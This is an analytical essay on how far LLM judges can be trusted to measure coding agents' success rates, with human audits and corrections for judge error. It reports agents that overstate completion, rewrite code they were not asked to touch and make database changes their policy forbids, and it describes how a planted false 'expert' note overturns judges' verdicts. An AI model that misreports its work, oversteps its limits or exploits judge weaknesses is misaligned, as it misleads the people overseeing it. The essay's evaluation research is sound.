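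Using different models works better than repeating votes from one model, but the gain is smaller than the number of models suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

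The majority vote of the nine was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel. Sentence puzzles on which people themselves disagree are a long way from coding sessions, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Human annotators had the same ambiguous items, though, and by the same measure Kohli found 5.8 effective votes among them. (Their own majority supplied the correct labels, which probably flatters them.)

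Retraining the judge doesn't add much either. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen model that differed only in their random starting point, and adding the second copy to a panel raised the number of effective votes by 0.11.

Correlated votes also make results look more certain than they are. The same team drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs from one category and had ten judges vote on each pair. In 28% of the samples, counting all 1,000 votes as separate observations produced a statistically significant result that disappeared when each pair was counted only once. The margin of error on a session success rate should likewise be based on the number of sessions, no matter how many times the judge scores each one.

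### The argument against self-grading

The argument doesn't need the judge to favour its own family. It has three premises:

1. An agent and a judge with the same training share misconceptions.
2. The agent's failures cluster where those misconceptions lie.
3. The judge has little information that could correct them.

If all three premises are true, a self-grading judge will miss far more failures than its general accuracy suggests. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about using AI agents for safety research. They argue that shared weights, data and training may make the agents' outputs more correlated than the work of human researchers, so a large body of findings could contain much less independent evidence than it seems to. They don't measure this effect, and the evidence on each of the three premises is mixed.

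#### Does the judge share the agent's misconceptions?

A fresh copy of the agent's model has the same gaps in knowledge, but a model doesn't always apply its knowledge the same way as agent and as judge. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then check whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to answer it. Some models wrote the question correctly and then chose another answer. Agreement between producing and checking varied considerably across 491 concepts.

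This inconsistency means a self-grading judge may catch the agent's error, but it may also reject good work for no reason. Consistency doesn't solve the problem. In a medical setting, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the models that agreed with themselves most also reproduced doctor-confirmed mistakes most often.

Checking can be easier than doing. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits. Similarly, if an agent fails for lack of skill, a judge that lacks the same skill could still see that it failed.

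Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, logic, mathematics and factual questions. They measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the table of 1,000 sessions above, the gain is 22 points (92% minus 70%) for the judge that misses 20% of failures and 9 points for the one that misses 60%.

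Checking helped most in mathematics and logic. It helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when it checked answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems wrongly accepted more of their own and their family's errors, but slightly fewer errors from other families. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and the problems didn't include coding sessions, so the size of the effect may be different for a current Claude judge.

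In coding, checking whether a program crashes is much easier than writing it, but checking whether an export feature does what the developer wanted is not, because the judge has to interpret the same short request as the agent. If both models wrongly take "export" to mean only the current page, the judge will check the file against the wrong standard and pass it.

#### Do failures cluster where the misconceptions lie?

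Many failures don't come from misconceptions. An agent can forget the second half of a request or leave a file half edited, and a judge running the same model can notice this by reading the transcript.

The best evidence on whether models repeat their mistakes when judging their own work comes from Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and then rate how likely each patch was to be correct. When models rated their own patches in a new context, they scored a randomly chosen passing patch above a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. That would be impossible if most failures came from misconceptions the model still had when it read the patch.

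This is a serious problem for the argument, but there are reasons to expect a session judge to do worse. The issues and fixes in SWE-bench come from public projects, so a model may have seen the fixes in training. Each issue also describes the fault in writing, often in more detail than "The export button isn't working". A good ranking also doesn't guarantee an accurate success rate, because the judge could rank every patch correctly and still set its pass mark too low.

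Agents often check their own work before they finish, which changes which failures are left for the judge. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models. They suggest this self-checking is why a further check by the same model added so little.

The judge from the voting example shows how strong this effect could be. An agent starts with 300 failures, half of them from a shared misconception. Before it finishes, it reviews its work with the same abilities as the judge, so it catches 10% of the failures from the misconception and 90% of the others. If it repairs everything it catches, 150 failures remain, and 135 of them come from the misconception. The agent's successes rise from 700 to 850, but the judge now misses 82% of the remaining failures instead of 50%, although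 its abilities haven't changed.

#### What else does the judge know?

A session judge can have information that the agent lacked when it made its mistake. If the user replies, "I need all of them, not just the first page," the judge can tell that the first file was incomplete, even if it would have made the same file itself. An error message can also reveal a mistake. These signals come from the user and the computer, so they don't depend on what Claude learned in training.

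Tests can repeat the agent's mistake. If an agent exports 25 rows when it should have exported more, then writes a test that expects 25, the test will pass and the judge will see that it passed. The user's reaction is better evidence, but the judge only has it if the user opened the file and said something about it. The reported success rate can therefore rise just because users check less.

This matters particularly for success without corrections, the definition behind Anthropic's 76%. If the user objected to the result, the session will probably fail the test, and the judge can easily see why. The sessions that can still count as successes are mostly those without an objection, where the judge has to rely on its own understanding of the task. The third premise is therefore fairly strong for the sessions that determine this rate, even though it is weak for sessions in general.

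#### What a fresh context removes

One fair defense of self-grading is that a new copy of the model isn't committed to the agent's earlier claims. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, the score for separating good patches from bad ones was 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same response, 0.92 in a later turn, and 0.99 in a new context. Telling the model that the patch was its own had little effect. Its ratings became less accurate because the patch was placed in its own part of the conversation.

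A smaller test produced weaker results. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, documents and presentation scripts generated by Claude Opus 4.6, then asked the same model to find them. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors the model found with the share of its reports that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored lower, at 21.7%. Song excluded one run because its records could not be verified.

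The fresh session found only 27% of the planted errors, so a new context doesn't guarantee a careful review. Song planted the errors, so they didn't come from the model's own misconceptions. The experiment can show whether the original conversation interferes with a review, but not whether two copies of the model share a blind spot.

### Separate graders in Claude Code and Managed Agents

Anthropic builds this kind of separation into two products. With Claude Code's goal command, a developer states a condition for finishing, and a separate model decides whether the agent has met it. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a separate grader with its own context checks the agent's work.

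Suppose the invoice developer sets the goal "the export button works and all tests pass". A separate grader should help if the agent says it has finished while three tests are failing. The agent may have convinced itself that those tests don't matter, but the grader has no reason to defend that conclusion. If the tests pass but the exported file stops at row 25, the grader has to decide what "works" means, and a Claude grader may well decide the same way the agent did.

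She would gain more from a better goal, such as "the file has one row for every invoice in the database". This gives both models information that their training didn't supply, and makes it hard for either to misread the request. But to write such a goal, she has to foresee the fault. If she had thought of the page limit, she could have put it in her first message.

A grader that decides when the agent may stop also affects what a success rate means. Lu and colleagues found that if a model keeps making new attempts until a checker accepts one, the share of accepted attempts that are correct approaches the checker's precision, which is the share of its passes that are correct. In the table of 1,000 sessions, precision is 92% for the judge that misses 20% of failures and 79% for the judge that misses 60%. A real agent revises its work in response to feedback instead of starting again, so its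 results could be better or worse.

If the developer then used the same judge to measure success, nearly every finished session would pass, because a session finished only when that judge passed it. The reported success rate would be close to 100% with either judge, although 8% of the sessions had failed in one case and 21% in the other.

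## How judges misread long coding sessions

A judge that shares none of the agent's misconceptions can still misread a session, because the agent wrote most of the evidence. The transcript of the invoice session doesn't include the exported file. A judge that can only read the transcript has to infer whether the file has every invoice, and the most direct statement about that is the agent's own claim that the export is now complete.

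If the judge believes an agent's false claim that it fixed the export, it records a false pass, which raises the reported success rate. The opposite mistake would require the agent to fix the export and then report that it hadn't, which is presumably rare.

### Faults that never reach the final message

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested an extreme case, a judge that is given only the user's request and the agent's final reply. The test used a simulated support desk where a program can identify the correct course of every run. Mohammadi inserted one faulty step into successful runs. Four types of fault left the final reply exactly the same.

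The judge, a small model with 14 billion parameters, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the clean runs just as often, and it couldn't have detected any of the faults because its input was the same with or without them. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

A judge can compare each step of a scripted support desk session with a correct course, but coding sessions usually don't have one, so a judge is unlikely to do as well on them. Comparing its results with those on clean runs is useful in any setting, because a judge that flags 60% of planted bugs has detected very little if it also flags half of the code without them.

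Coding agents may not mention all their changes in their final messages. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures 11 kinds of misbehavior on about 7,400 small tasks built for the study, such as writing a function or deleting a file. Programs detect seven of them by parsing the code or comparing the files before and after. For the other four, a judge reads the agent's execution logs and decides, for example, whether the agent met the task's goal.

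In 50.5% of cases on the code-writing tasks, smolagents, an agent running GPT-5, altered descriptions in the code that it should have left alone. The judge found that it had missed the goal in only 9.5% of cases. So in at least 41% of cases, the agent made an unrequested change and still passed on the goal. The judge had to decide only whether the agent did the task, so these passes aren't necessarily errors. But a developer may not count a session as a success if the agent rewrote her documentation, in which case a judge that considers only the goal will report a higher success rate than she would.

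### How lenient judges are

In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high schools, and each model then judged all the feedback. As a group, the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

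Explanations of bugs in school exercises are a long way from coding sessions, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to Claude Code. They do show how much a lenient judge can hide. With a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, the reported rate would be

0.96 × 30% + 0.75 × 70% = 81%

for an agent that truly succeeds 30% of the time, and 90% for one that succeeds 70% of the time. An improvement of 40 points would look like one of about 8.

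Such a judge would also report 75% for an agent that never succeeded. Anthropic's judge can't have been that lenient at the start of its six-month chart, because it reported only about 26% on open-ended tasks. Its leniency by May 2026 is harder to estimate, because there may have been fewer user complaints to go on.

AICET also tried combining the 14 judges by majority vote, but this only reduced the largest error in a model's estimated score from 17.6% to 14.8%. The error fell to 2.8% when AICET instead rejected any feedback that at least four judges objected to. This works because these judges rarely object to good feedback.

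*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on complete agent runs. Its dataset contains 1,302 runs in which four models used websites to shop, post on forums or update IT records. Six experts labeled whether each run succeeded, had side effects or got stuck in a loop. A second expert also labeled some of the runs and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

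The most precise of the 12 judges, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. The benchmarks' own rules were more precise, at 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. A rule written for one expected result can fail an agent that finds a different, equally valid one.

These figures also give the direction of the error. The number of correct passes is both the precision times all passes and the sensitivity times all true successes, so

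reported rate / true rate = sensitivity / precision

Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of reported successes to true ones. This ratio is 83.1 / 69.8, or 1.19, for GPT-4o and 55.9 / 83.8, or 0.67, for the rule-based checks. If 30 of 100 runs truly succeeded, GPT-4o would report about 36 successes and the rules would count about 20. Across all 12 judges, the ratio ranged from 1.06 to 1.57. A company that compares a judge's success rate on real sessions with a rule-based benchmark score could therefore see a large gap even if its agent does equally well on both.

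The judges in this study are old, and newer ones may be more precise, but giving a judge more input made little difference. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 61.5% with a text description of the final page, 64.5% with a screenshot and 62.1% with both. It was also poor at identifying side effects. With the text description, it caught 71% of the real ones, but only about 7% of those it reported were real. Failing every run with a reported side effect would have made the success rate far too low.

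### Consistent verdicts on tau2-bench

Running a judge again to see whether its verdict changes gives little reassurance that the verdict is right, as Im (2026) shows in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent must follow a written policy while serving simulated airline and retail customers and changing their bookings or orders in a database. GPT-4.1 mini judged the transcripts of 2,160 conversations twice each. Its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations.

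The judge's 56.2% agreement with the benchmark is only slightly better than chance. The judge passed about 96% of the conversations and the benchmark passed 53%, so they would agree 53% of the time by chance, and kappa is only about 0.07. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that the benchmark failed. The judge failed a conversation that the benchmark passed in just 17 of the 2,160.

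The benchmark's scoring, which Im calls native scoring, uses a prepared answer for each task that lists the actions the agent must take and the correct final state of the database. A program compares these with what happened, and the agent passes only if everything matches. The program never reads the agent's account, so a polite message about a cancelled booking can't affect the score.

Native scoring can still be wrong, because the prepared answer may leave out an acceptable solution and an agent can break the policy on the way to the right final state. To measure its error rate, Im and a colleague labeled 120 conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. After weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 conversations, native scoring matched their final labels on task success 82% of the time. It wrongly failed 11% of all conversations and wrongly passed 7%. The two labelers agreed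 on 84% of the sample before discussing their differences. Native scoring therefore shouldn't be treated as truth, but it comes much closer than this judge did.

Im's error rates also make it possible to work out the success rate each evaluator would report. The judges in this table read the full transcripts:

| Scored by | Success rate | Verdicts matching the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | – |
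| GPT-4.1 mini | 94% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 15% | 58% |
| Native scoring | 53% | 82% |

A quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts are wrong, but the success rate calculated from them is almost exactly right because its false passes and false fails happen to cancel out.

Adding the policy document lowered Sol's rate from 57% to 15%. Sol then marked 40 of the 55 conversations that the two people had judged entirely correct as failures. The document made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini. Changing the judge's model or adding a page to its instructions could therefore move a success rate by tens of percentage points while the agent stays the same.

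In 11 of the labeled conversations, the agent changed the database when the policy forbade it. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that didn't qualify, and the agent cancelled it anyway and the conversation ended pleasantly. GPT-4.1 mini passed at least 10 of the 11, even when it had the policy, and Sol passed 6 when it didn't have the policy. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking only whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred. The rule can't replace a judge, because it missed 25 cases in which the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

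The sample is small, all the judges came from OpenAI, and both annotators worked at the same company. Customer service also has written rules about what the agent may do, which most coding sessions lack. The rates will differ elsewhere, but a 98% match between repeated verdicts would be equally weak evidence of accuracy.

### What changes as sessions get longer

Long transcripts often don't fit into the judge's input, so researchers shorten them. Tang and colleagues, for example, cut the middle of long agent turns. Im found a case where cutting text caused an error. In some conversations, a second model had to approve each database change before the agent made it, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. One customer's order status appeared at character 950, so the model couldn't confirm it and rejected a legitimate change to the order five times. The agent never made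 the change.

That error would lower a success rate, but cutting a transcript can also raise it, for example by removing the output of a failed test. When Im's own judge was given the full transcripts, its agreement with people improved by only two points. But those transcripts had at most about 26,000 characters, and a coding session with a hundred actions can be many times longer.

Judges also do worse when they see everything. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges became less accurate as the agents' runs grew longer, most steeply when a judge had to compare two complete runs. Some of their typical mistakes matter more in long sessions:

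- Weak judges often rewarded an agent for completing the user's original plan after the user had changed it. If the invoice developer asks for a PDF halfway through and gets a perfect spreadsheet, such a judge may pass the session, which raises the success rate.
- Judges gave credit for trying again after an error, even when the new attempt could not work. This also favors a pass.
- When a task needed no tools, judges often preferred an agent that used them anyway to one that answered directly. This helps busy agents and penalizes efficient ones, so its effect on a success rate depends on the agent.

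*AgentJudgeBench* tested judges on 3,808 cases of agents calling tools in sequences where later steps depend on earlier ones. The judges became less reliable as the tasks got harder, and giving them the correct answer had mixed results. If difficulty has the same effect in coding sessions, Anthropic's judge is least reliable on the open-ended tasks that produced the 76%.

Long sessions also contain more mistakes that the agent has already fixed. If an agent breaks a test and then repairs it, a judge that still counts the broken test against it will record a false fail. Human annotators also find corrected mistakes hard to judge. When Im and the second annotator first labeled whether the agent had followed the policy, they agreed on only 65% of conversations. They then decided to ignore missteps that the agent had corrected by the end, labeled the conversations again and agreed on 74%, but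 kappa was still only 0.31. If a judge's instructions don't cover corrected mistakes, the judge has to choose how to treat them, and a stricter choice lowers the success rate.

### When code only looks good

A judge that reads code without running it may give too much weight to how the code looks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes code that contained passwords for a live system and silently discarded every error. A human reviewer gave it 2 out of 5. The judge gave it 4, treating the part that hid the errors as a safety feature and praising it as defensive. If the invoice export were written this way, it could fail without any message, and the judge might give it a higher score for that.

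Judges can also mark down good work because of how it is presented. In another case, a judge failed an agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase. We can't tell from these individual cases which error is more common.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared AI judges' choices with those of the developers who had asked for the code. The developers saw two models' outputs while they worked and chose the one they preferred. Thirteen judges then chose between the same outputs, shown in both orders. The table counts only verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed, and guessing would score 50%. The last column comes from a sample of 30 examples.

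| | Best judge matched the developer | Other people matched the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Completing code in an editor | 68% | 83% |
| Help with code in a chat | 67% | 70% |
| Editing code on request | 56% | 67% |

In chat, the best judge did nearly as well as other people, so much of the remaining disagreement may be personal taste. Judges also preferred longer explanations than developers did. The gap between the best judge and other people was wider for completions, where judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear.

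A developer may pick a snippet that reads well but turns out to be broken, so her choice doesn't prove quality. But a session's success is supposed to mean that she got what she wanted, and a judge that predicts her preferences poorly will sometimes get this wrong. These comparisons between two outputs don't show whether a pass rate would be too high or too low. But if each new agent explains its work at greater length, a judge's preference for long explanations may raise the pass rate over time even when the code is no better.

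### Judges that inspect and run the work

An obvious remedy is to let the judge check the result directly. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that evaluators should grade records in external systems, such as databases, instead of the transcript in which the agent describes its work.

In 2024, Zhuge and colleagues introduced a judge of this kind called Agent-as-a-Judge, which can use tools and examine the agent's steps. According to Yu, they tested it on coding agents that had worked on 55 AI development tasks. In one comparison, its decisions differed from those of the majority of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for an ordinary model judge.

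Those tasks came with a list of requirements, so the judge had specific things to check. The invoice developer never wrote such a list, and the judge would also need her data. If the judge ran the application on a sample of 20 invoices, the file would look complete.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges the agent's complete record and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. They then added one false sentence to the judge's instructions, saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and found that it did, or did not, meet the requirements. This sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had previously got right. Even a remark from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten.

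In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the run because the supposed expert had failed it in a note. In 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. They also changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer. The extra checking may not have done harm, since difficult cases take longer to investigate and leave more room for doubt.

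On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did, which would lower the reported success rate. SWE-bench Verified was the exception. Brown and colleagues suggest that judges are harder to persuade that an agent failed when its tests have passed. Coding sessions often end with passing tests too, so their reported success rate is probably more at risk of being too high than too low.

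The false claim still had about half its effect when it appeared among the agent's own messages instead of in the judge's instructions. An agent's confident "the export is now complete" appears in the same place, though without an expert's name attached. The effect in the instructions matters for developers who have a cheap model screen sessions first and pass its label to a better judge, because the judge may repeat the cheap model's mistakes even after finding evidence against them.

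## Human audits and correcting the reported rate

To measure how far a judge's errors have shifted a success rate, someone has to find out what happened in a sample of sessions and compare the findings with the judge's verdicts. This comparison gives the judge's error rates, which a developer can use to correct the success rate for the unchecked sessions.

### Drawing the sessions

Suppose a judge has scored 10,000 open-ended sessions and passed 7,600 of them. The 76% matches Anthropic's June chart, but the other numbers are invented. An auditor randomly picks 200 of the passed sessions and 200 of the failed ones. A random sample of 400 from the whole set would include only about 96 failed sessions, too few for a good estimate of how often the judge rejects good work. The auditor repeats this for each tier, since a judge that is accurate on routine tasks may do much worse on open-ended ones.

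People at Anthropic already review some agent transcripts, but not a random sample. According to Business Today, an automated system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000 from the company's internal agents, and about 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers. The reviewers can learn from these cases how often a flag was right, but not how many bad transcripts the system failed to flag. An audit that covered only sessions with complaints would have the same problem, because most false passes draw no complaint.

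In the example, 20 of the 200 passed sessions turn out to be failures, so 10% of the judge's passes are false. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.042

or about 4 points either way. Halving it would take four times as many sessions. Even if the audit had found no false passes among the 200, the true share could still be as high as 1.5% or so.

The formula treats the sessions as unrelated. If the 200 sessions come from only 20 engineers, some of whom write much clearer requests than others, the real margin is wider. If there are enough engineers, it is better to take one session from each.

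Suppose also that 40 of the 200 failed sessions turn out to be successes. The auditor checked one in 38 of the passes but one in 12 of the fails, so the counts have to be scaled up before anyone combines them:

| | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 6,840 | 760 | 7,600 |
| Judge fails | 480 | 1,920 | 2,400 |
| Total | 7,320 | 2,680 | 10,000 |

The estimated true success rate is 73.2%, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points. The judge's sensitivity is 93% (6,840 of 7,320) and its specificity is 72% (1,920 of 2,680).

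The scaling step is easy to miss. Without it, the raw counts of 180 correct passes, 20 false passes, 40 false fails and 160 correct fails give a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 89%. Both figures are wrong, and the specificity makes the judge look much better at catching failures than it is. A company that publishes its two-by-two table should therefore also publish how many sessions the judge passed and failed in total.

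### Labelling them

Two people who know the programming language, and preferably the project, then label each session independently. The auditor mixes passed and failed sessions in random order and hides the judge's verdict. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, a false note from a supposed expert overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and there is little reason to think people would ignore such a note entirely.

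Each labeller could start by reading only the user's messages and writing down what a finished job would be. For the invoice session, that might be "a spreadsheet with every invoice in it". A labeller who reads the agent's explanation first may adopt its interpretation of the request and check the file against the wrong standard.

The labellers should also use the same definition of success as the reported rate. For "succeeded without requiring corrections", they should record separately whether the user got what she wanted and whether the work needed correcting. The audit would then also show how many of the sessions outside the 76% ended well after a correction, which can't be determined from the chart.

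Labellers can't reliably answer either question by reading alone. In the *GAUGE* study of customer service, people rated conversations without knowing the outcomes, and the ones they found satisfying had failed as often as the rest. So the labellers should restore the project to its state at the end of the session, start the application, click the button and compare the number of rows with the number of invoices in the database. The database should hold a realistic amount of data, since the fault wouldn't show up with 20 sample invoices.

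They can also ask the user. She knows what she meant by "export" and whether she rewrote the function the next morning. But she may not know that the file is incomplete, and her memory of one session among dozens will fade within days. The two kinds of evidence reveal different failures, so both are worth collecting.

Labellers will still be unable to settle some sessions, because the project has moved on or the task needed a computing cluster that is no longer available. Dropping these sessions without reporting them can bias the result. Suppose the labellers settle only 180 of the 200 passed sessions and find 18 failures. That is 10% of the settled sessions, but the failure rate among all 200 could be from 9%, if every unsettled session succeeded, to 19%, if every one failed. Publishing the number of unsettled sessions lets readers calculate that range.

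When the two people disagree, a third can decide, or they can discuss the case. Either way, the auditor should keep and publish the original labels. Agreement after a discussion is always high, so it is a poor measure of how hard the sessions were to label.

If one label takes an hour, labeling 400 sessions twice takes 800 hours, or twenty working weeks for one person. Doing this for every combination of the four tiers and six models in Anthropic's chart would take that person more than nine years. But an audit could begin with the newest model on open-ended tasks, and a second person could label only a quarter of the sessions to measure disagreement, which would take 500 hours in total. That seems reasonable for a company that uses the result to tell the public how fast AI is improving.

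Privacy is an obstacle to auditing customers' sessions, which researchers could do only with the customers' consent. It is a much smaller obstacle for the June chart, because those sessions belong to Anthropic's own engineers, and the company can ask them for consent.

Nor should secrecy prevent publication. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment to keep it from competitors, but a table with four counts for each tier contains no code, no research ideas and nothing about how the company trains its models. (Whether an outside organisation should do the counting is a separate matter, for the next section.)

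### When the people are wrong

Some facts about a session can be checked without human labels. Anthropic could use records that Claude Code keeps automatically to check whether a session had changed any code. No such record shows whether the user got what she wanted, and the company has warned that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

Long sessions can be hard for people to judge if they only read the transcript. A session with a hundred actions and thousands of lines of output is exhausting to follow, and a tired reader will fall back on the agent's summary at the end. But auditors can also check the result itself, and counting the rows in a spreadsheet is no harder after a long session than after a short one. If people can't tell from the transcript whether a long session succeeded, it is hard to see why anyone should trust a model that reads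 the same transcript. This difficulty is a reason to use better evidence or to report the rate with more uncertainty.

An audit can also work with fallible people, provided someone estimates how fallible they are. If two people are equally accurate and err independently, with each right in a share *a* of sessions, they agree in a share

a² + (1 − a)²

of them, because they are either both right or both wrong. In Im's study of customer service, two labellers agreed on 84% of conversations before discussing them. That corresponds to each being right about 91% of the time. If a third equally good person breaks the ties, the final label is right about 98% of the time.

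Such slips make the judge look worse than it is. Suppose 10% of the passed sessions truly failed. One person who mislabels 9% of sessions at random will catch most of those failures but also call many good sessions failures. That person will report that about 17% of the passes were false. With the third person breaking ties, the figure falls to about 12%.

Mistakes that the labellers share with the judge have the opposite effect and lower the number of false passes the audit finds. If the labellers believe the agent's confident last message in half of the sessions where it fooled the judge, they will find false passes in only 5% of the passed sessions. Two labellers who are both fooled will also agree with each other, so high agreement between them doesn't rule out this error.

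The auditor can test for this with a smaller sample. Two people label some sessions from the transcript alone, and two others run the code for the same sessions. If the readers pass many sessions whose code doesn't work, a low error rate from a transcript-only audit is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

### The automation index

Anthropic faced the problem of human disagreement when it introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index rates how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. It has six levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude leads 26% of this work. In February, the figure was less than 1%.

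A Claude judge rated the work, and staff also rated some of it. The judge and a staff member reportedly chose the same level 59% of the time, while two staff members did so 35% of the time. The judge and staff were within one level 97% of the time.

The figures don't show that Claude is a better rater than the staff. A consistent rater will agree with inconsistent raters more often than they agree with each other, whether or not the consistent rater is right.

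Suppose the judge rates 100 pieces of work, all as AL3. A strict staff member rates 60 of them AL3 and the other 40 AL2, while a generous colleague rates 60 AL3 and the other 40 AL4. Each person matches the judge 60% of the time and is never more than one level away from it. The two people match each other only when both choose AL3, which happens in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases if their disagreements with the judge are independent.

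These invented numbers come very close to the reported ones, and the agreement rates are the same whichever level is correct. The judge is always right if the correct level is AL3 for every item. If it is AL2 for every item, the judge is always wrong and the strict colleague is right 40% of the time.

Chance also accounts for part of the agreement. Business Today reports that AI has at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work and that no area has reached full autonomy, so most ratings must fall on a few middle levels. Suppose the split is 2% at AL0, 7% at AL1, 30% at AL2, 35% at AL3 and 26% at AL4. Two raters assigning levels at random in those proportions would match exactly 29% of the time and come within one level 72% of the time. The 97% agreement within one level is much less striking when chance alone would give 72%, and the staff's 35% exact agreement is barely better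 than the 29% expected by chance. Kappa would be about 0.43 between judge and staff and 0.09 between two staff members.

A one-level difference also matters for this index because the 26% depends on the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose Claude actually leads 17% of the work and another 44% belongs at AL3. If the judge rated a fifth of the AL3 work one level too high, it would report about 26%. That is about 50% higher than the true figure, even though every rating would be within one level of the correct one.

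A steady error of that kind can't explain most of the rise, because the judge rated hardly anything AL4 in February. It could contribute if some work that used to be AL2 is now AL3, where the judge can make that error.

Staff ratings that match each other 35% of the time are also a poor standard for testing any judge. I would first look into why the staff disagree, which I expect to help more than collecting more ratings.

 

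If one person goes by the hours Claude worked and another goes by who had the idea, they are answering different questions, and averaging their answers won't produce a correct one. A page of worked examples for each level would probably help more than a better model. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the index, and they will need such examples too.

### The alternative annotator test

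In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators, who may disagree with one another. They object that ordinary agreement figures have no pass mark, so nobody can say whether an F1 score of 0.6, for example, is good enough. Their test gives a yes or no answer and requires at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items that they have labelled.

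Suppose three engineers and a judge each label 100 sessions as passes or fails. The test then goes as follows:

1. Set one engineer aside. For each session, check whether the judge or that engineer agrees better with the other two. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate the share of sessions in which the judge did at least as well as the engineer, and the share in which the engineer did at least as well as the judge.
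3. Subtract an allowance, called ε, from the engineer's share, because a judge costs less than a person and may be worth using even if it is slightly worse.
4. Use a t-test to decide whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced share. If so, the judge has won against that engineer.
5. Repeat the process for the other two engineers, with a stricter threshold for significance to allow for running several related tests.

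The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people, so with three engineers it must win against at least two. To compare several judges, Calderon and colleagues also suggest averaging each judge's share from the second step over all the people. This average is the probability that the judge's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen person.

The test covered six models and ten datasets of language and image tasks, whose annotators ranged from crowd workers to experts. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. Showing the model examples generally helped, but asking it to reason step by step or combining several answers didn't bring similar gains.

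The test is better than quoting one agreement figure, particularly because it also measures how well people do on the same items. But Calderon and colleagues explicitly assume that true labels are unavailable and use the other annotators' answers in their place. The judge in the example with the strict and generous colleagues would do well on this test, even if AL3 was always the wrong level. If all three engineers only read transcripts, a judge that accepts the same false reports as they do will also do well.

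A judge can also pass the test and still report the wrong success rate. Suppose 90% of sessions truly succeed and each of three engineers labels 90% of sessions correctly, erring independently. A judge that marks every session a success without reading it would report a 100% success rate. It would beat a given engineer on about 7% of sessions, mostly good ones that she wrongly failed and her colleagues passed. She would beat the judge on an equal share, mostly bad sessions that all three engineers failed, and they would tie on the rest. With an ε of 0.1, a typical sample of 100 sessions is enough for the judge to win against each engineer.

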